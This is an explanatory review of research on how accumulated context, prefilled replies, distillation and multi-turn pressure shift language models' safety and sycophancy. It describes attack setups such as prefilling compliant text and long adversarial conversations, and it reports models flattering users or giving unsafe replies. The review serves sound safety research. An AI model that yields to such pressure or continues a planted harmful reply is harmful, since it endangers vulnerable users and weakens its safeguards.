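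The best evidence on post-training comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek trained several existing models on reasoning produced by its R1 model. This raised the share of unsafe replies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 7.9% to 58.6% on one set of requests with the added text at the end of the user's message. Size and pretraining cannot explain the change, because the two versions share both. The same kind of training made Qwen3-8B more resistant to text in that position, so distillation does not always have this effect. Still, more post-training can make a model easier to shift if the extra data serve a purpose other than safety.

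The researchers also tested eight commercial models. On one set of requests, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini 3 models all gave unsafe replies less than 2% of the time without added text. When the researchers added compliant text as if the model had written it, GPT-5.2's rate stayed at 0.2% and Claude's rose to 3.5%, but the Gemini models' rates rose to 76% and 84%.

Part of that difference may come from the services used to run the models. Claude's interface let developers write the start of a reply, and the researchers adapted the same message format for models without that documented feature. DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe replies 60% of the time through one interface and 93% through another, so sending the same text through different interfaces may not give a model the same context.

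### Whether newer, larger or more heavily trained models shift less

GPT-5.2's answers shifted little in all three studies, at least by the studies' own measures. That may reflect something OpenAI does in training, but the studies can't show what.

Newer models do better on average in some tests, with many exceptions. Li, Zhen and colleagues found large improvements from older to newer Mistral and Qwen models. But three models from the second half of 2025, including Seed-OSS-36B, were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from July 2024. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models received a record of misaligned actions as though it were their own. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than model size did.

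The advantage of newer models is less clear where the context isn't obviously harmful. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested how often irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of models used as judges. Beyond chance, the cues changed 14.0 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and a median of 9.7 for five judges from 2026. Li and colleagues gave released models the worked examples of false rules from *When Context Misleads*. Of the answers that matched either the real rule or the false one, 55% matched the real one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best, and 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Worked examples were also the cue whose effect reasoning strengthened in the moral tests, so neither being newer nor reasoning seems to protect models much from them.

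Size has no consistent effect even among one company's models. In November 2025, Anthropic's newest models were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from smallest to largest. The company had them continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun. Where users had discussed suicide or self-harm, the share of appropriate responses was 36% for the earlier Opus 4.1, 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. In conversations that tested for sycophancy, the smaller models did better, with Haiku 4.5 correcting course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%.

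Anthropic attributes Haiku's result to training that emphasized pushing back. Testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, and the company reduced it in Opus 4.5. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* also found Haiku 4.5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.5, at about 91% against 76%, and suggests this is because Haiku's safety training was more recent. The two models came out about two weeks apart, so a deliberate difference in training seems the likelier explanation.

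None of these studies measures how much safety training a model has had. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of such training. Researchers identified the kinds of pushback that led Claude to flatter people asking about relationships, and built training scenarios from them. Opus 4.7, which was trained on these scenarios, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. It also did better on other subjects when continuing conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. But Anthropic notes that many things change between model generations, and does not attribute the improvement to the new data. To do so, it would have to train a second copy of Opus 4.7 without that data.

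## Conversations that unfold over many turns

In the comparisons of released models, every model received the same earlier text, but in a real conversation the model writes much of that text itself. Each reply stays in the context and can influence the next one, so an early concession can lead to later ones. Two models given the same first message therefore soon have different conversation histories.

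This feedback can turn a small difference between models into a large one. Suppose a model gives in on 5% of turns as long as it has held firm throughout, and on 50% of turns once it has given in for the first time. A second model is identical except that its first figure is 2%. The chance that each model gives in at a particular turn is then:

| Turn | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
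| 10 | 22% | 10% |
| 50 | 46% | 32% |

Length has no effect of its own in this example. A model that has not conceded in 49 turns is as likely to concede on the next turn as it was on the first. The average gets worse only because a growing share of conversations contain a concession, so a falling average does not prove that long contexts weaken the effect of a model's training. Feedback can also make a model less likely to concede, because its refusals stay in the context too, and in Wolf and colleagues' analysis the user has to outweigh them.

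### Removing a model's own replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much models need their own earlier replies. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the later user messages with the full history and with shortened versions of it. GPT-5 compared the answers. When the researchers cut each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary, the new answers were often better than with the full replies. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly, and removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it substantially. About 36% of the later messages needed no history.

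Keeping a model's full earlier replies in the context sometimes harmed its later answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 of GPT-5.2's answers for errors carried over from earlier replies, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. It flagged 104 answers (14.3%), from 59 of the 150 conversations. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data with one method, then asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old code, which introduced a bug.

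To test whether length alone caused the errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length. All 96 errors in the three most common categories disappeared. The definition of these errors partly guarantees that result, because a model can't repeat an invented fact from a reply that has been removed. School mathematics problems give better evidence, since the researchers scored them as right or wrong. Models do worse on these problems when the user reveals the details one message at a time, and leaving out the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some cases, a detail the model invented early on had caused errors in its later steps.

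### Changes that the user takes back

Users often suggest a change and then drop it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, built a benchmark of such conversations. In one task, a user asks what four bags cost, proposes two bags instead, and then decides to stay with four. The answer should remain $300, but a model may calculate the price of two.

The benchmark has 414 tasks in code, mathematics, database queries and tool calls. Eight models received each task both in a single message and spread over several messages. In further versions, the user asked two clarifying questions, or proposed a change and then accepted or rejected it. Average accuracy was as follows.

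| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single message | 91.7% |
| Several messages | 55.4% |
| Several messages, with clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Several messages, with an accepted change | 49.9% |
| Several messages, with a rejected change | 47.4% |

Most of the loss came from spreading the task over several messages, before the user had proposed any change. When the user proposed a change and then rejected it, performance fell another 8.1 percentage points. The drop was almost as large, 7.5 points, when the researchers put the task, the proposal and the rejection into one message, so this error does not depend on the model's own replies. The replies are a more plausible cause of the larger loss from spreading out the task. That would fit Huang and colleagues' results in mathematics.

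When a rejected change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer contained the rejected content 60% of the time. Accuracy fell further as rejected proposals accumulated. After four, average accuracy in four models was 20.8 points lower than with none, compared with 8.1 points lower after four rounds of neutral clarification.

GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed accurate over several messages in code but not in other areas. Each cell below gives a model's percentage accuracy for a single message, several messages, and several messages with a rejected change.

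| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 96, 93, 85 | 98, 95, 93 |
| Mathematics | 95, 77, 62 | 98, 56, 54 |
| Database queries | 94, 43, 36 | 93, 36, 36 |
| Tool calls | 87, 41, 34 | 94, 38, 34 |

The proposed changes were easier to handle in code, where they affected only a function's name, than in mathematics, where a new number means redoing the calculation. That cannot explain why both models also performed well when a coding task was simply given in pieces. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may have helped. But not every recent model benefited, as two clarifying questions cut Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy in code from 88% to 58%.

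Across the four kinds of task, a rejected change lowered scores by an average of 18.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 11.7 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 10.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, 9.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.8 for Qwen3.6-27B, 2.9 for Sonnet 5 and 2.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two 8-billion-parameter models had large drops, but they are also the oldest of the group, so size may not be the reason.

Training unrelated to safety reduced these errors. Chen and colleagues trained four models to answer a full conversation as each would answer a single, complete statement of the task. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points. In conversations with a rejected change, it rose from 31.5% to 38.6%, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

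### Repeated disagreement

In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In debates, they assigned the model a position, and the user kept repeating the same statement of disagreement. In a second scenario, the user asked a question that rested on a stereotype, then defended the stereotype. In a third, the question rested on a factual error. GPT-4o judged every reply, and the main score is the number of turns before the model first failed.

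The table compares base models with their tuned versions. Base models tended to repeat themselves in debates, so the researchers instead measured how often a model kept its position after the first disagreement. Each cell gives the base model's result, then the tuned model's.

| Pair | Debate, position kept | Stereotypes, turns | Factual errors, turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71%, 15% | 1.33, 0.72 | 1.65, 1.93 |
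| Qwen2.5 14B | 100%, 98% | 1.41, 1.14 | 2.12, 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89%, 100% | 1.77, 1.32 | 2.15, 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94%, 45% | 1.53, 0.85 | 1.59, 1.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100%, 99% | 1.99, 1.39 | 2.40, 1.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92%, 86% | 1.17, 2.36 | 1.51, 1.86 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies sycophancy. In debates and on stereotypes, five of the six tuned models gave in more readily than their base models. Factual errors were the only category where the researchers report no clear trend, and there four of the six tuned models held out longer. Yang and colleagues found a similar split between opinions and facts.

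The debate result is weak evidence because the gap is large only in the two smallest pairs, and a base model can appear to hold its position just by repeating its last reply. The base models also needed sample conversations in the prompt before they could chat, and these samples showed both giving in and holding firm. On stereotypes, many of the failures came before any pressure was applied. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B lasted an average of 0.72 turns, so it must have failed on its first reply in at least 28% of conversations.

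Size had a more consistent effect. In the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model lasted longer in every scenario that Hong and colleagues scored by turns, with or without post-training. In debates, the tuned Qwen2.5 models lasted 0.83 turns at 7 billion parameters, 3.65 at 14 billion and 4.90 at 72 billion. Some of this gain may come from better instruction following, since the prompt told the model to defend its position. A different prompt could also make up for smaller size, as the 7-billion-parameter model lasted 4.02 turns when the researchers told it to reason as a person named Andrew.

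Reasoning models did better too. DeepSeek-R1 held out longer than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, in all three scenarios (4.85 turns versus 4.16, 2.72 versus 1.99, and 3.21 versus 2.88). When reasoning models did give in, they usually offered counterarguments first, whereas ordinary chat models tended to accept the user's assumption at once.

A model can score well on the benchmark through stubbornness as well as sound judgment. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that the user never gives a valid reason to change position, so any change counts as a failure.

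### Beliefs after debate and reading

Some shifts in belief happen without any pressure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after four activities. In one, two models debated opposite sides. In another, one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds. Both used moral dilemmas and safety-related requests that one model in the pair had accepted and the other had refused.

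The other two activities used 51 political survey questions, and nobody tried to persuade the model. It either read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them on the web and wrote a report.

The researchers measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure actions, they gave it a task in which each choice, such as booking a vegan restaurant, implied a position. They used GPT-5-mini to classify which position the model's choice reflected. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

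| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7, 40.6 | 72.7, 43.3 | 13.5, 10.1 | 1.7, 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9, 40.0 | 27.2, 37.8 | 18.4, 17.8 | 10.6, 14.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4, 17.8 | 24.4, 19.4 | 6.7, 15.6 | 5.3, 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4, 23.9 | 37.8, 25.0 | 12.2, 9.1 | 10.1, 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0, 25.6 | 9.5, 23.6 |
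| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2, 23.3 | 10.8, 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs most in conversation, but some of those changes may have been toward refusing safety-related requests. Claude often refused these requests, and Geng and colleagues note that its refusals tended to persuade its partner that a request might be harmful. GPT-5's changes therefore do not necessarily mean that its safety training failed. Each model's result also depends on its partners, which differed because the researchers paired models from different developers.

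Debate seems to shift beliefs more than reading does, perhaps because the model adds its own arguments to the context. But the two conditions used different questions, so the difference could come from the subject matter. In the persuasion condition, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. A two-round test that measured only stated beliefs would have missed much of the effect.

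gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted only slightly after reading, which Geng and colleagues attribute to a limited ability to learn from long contexts. If so, better long-context ability would make a model easier to shift. But they did not measure that ability, and DeepSeek's stated beliefs changed after reading almost as often as GPT-5's and Gemini's.

Another experiment tested whether a few relevant sentences caused the shifts. With selected conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its stated belief in 90% of cases. The figure was still 90% after the researchers masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. They conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than specific information about the topic. But the ten closest sentences on their own changed 77% of answers, so the relevant sentences and the rest of the text were each enough to produce most of the effect in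 this model.

### Harmful requests over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested what happens when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. They used two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model played the user, with instructions to keep pressing for the same goal. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

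The researchers built complete trees for short conversations. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and the branching continued to depth 11, the model's sixth reply. Each tree ended in 2,048 replies, and they built ten trees for each model and request. A complete tree soon becomes too large to compute, so for long conversations they followed single paths to depth 101, the model's 51st reply. They ran 50 such conversations with each of 50 random seeds. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

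| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Safety fell in every case, most steeply in the first few replies. The numbers can't be used to rank the models, because a more capable model also plays a more capable attacker. The starting rates are also rough, because there are only 20 first replies for each model and request, two from each of ten trees.

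As the conversations went on, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's replies kept getting less safe, so the decline was not simply due to a more aggressive attacker. Salmani and Lewis think this suggests that the history matters, since earlier requests and concessions remain in the context. They caution that it does not show that accumulated context is the only cause. A message that looks harmless can still serve a harmful goal, and the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's own replies all increase together. The classifier may also judge a reply differently as the conversation around it becomes more hostile.

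To separate some of these causes, researchers could take the same conversations, keep only those with no unsafe reply so far, and calculate how often the next reply is unsafe. If that rate stayed near its starting level, early concessions would explain most of the decline, as in the worked example. If it rose, persistence or length would be making unsafe replies more likely even without an earlier concession. Researchers could also replace a model's first unsafe reply with a refusal and continue the conversation from there.

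*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional beliefs, found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour developed very differently from turn to turn, which averages can hide. It also found large differences between ChatGPT's chat interface and the developer interface that most researchers use, so automated tests may not match what users experience.

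### Developers' own measurements

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

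In Anthropic's published evaluations on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk, and the newer Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In conversations of several turns, the rates were 56% and 86%, which widened the gap between the models from 1.4 points to 30. Anthropic also held the conversations to a higher standard, checking whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so the lower scores are not purely an effect of length.

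Anthropic's sycophancy tests show how much it can matter which model wrote the earlier replies. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 when another Claude model led them through dozens of exchanges. But when Opus 4.5 took over older models' conversations, it rarely corrected course. It may have become much better at avoiding a first concession than at recovering from one. However, Anthropic had not selected those older conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

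OpenAI has since reported improvements in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that the company's latest models at the time stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. It also reports that the October version of GPT-5 stayed safer as conversations about self-harm and suicide grew longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 documentation explains that such tests typically begin with undesired replies from earlier models, so they measure recovery as well as resistance.

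OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain. Part of the improvement came from training ChatGPT to make more use of context. A request that looks ordinary on its own can be dangerous after earlier signs of distress, and a model that ignored those signs would answer it. Safeguards in long conversations therefore depend on the model giving more weight to warning signs and less to repeated pressure and its own past concessions.

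The newest results are consistent with the earlier ones but less detailed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) directly links alignment to long-context ability. It reports, without giving figures, that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training a model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer.
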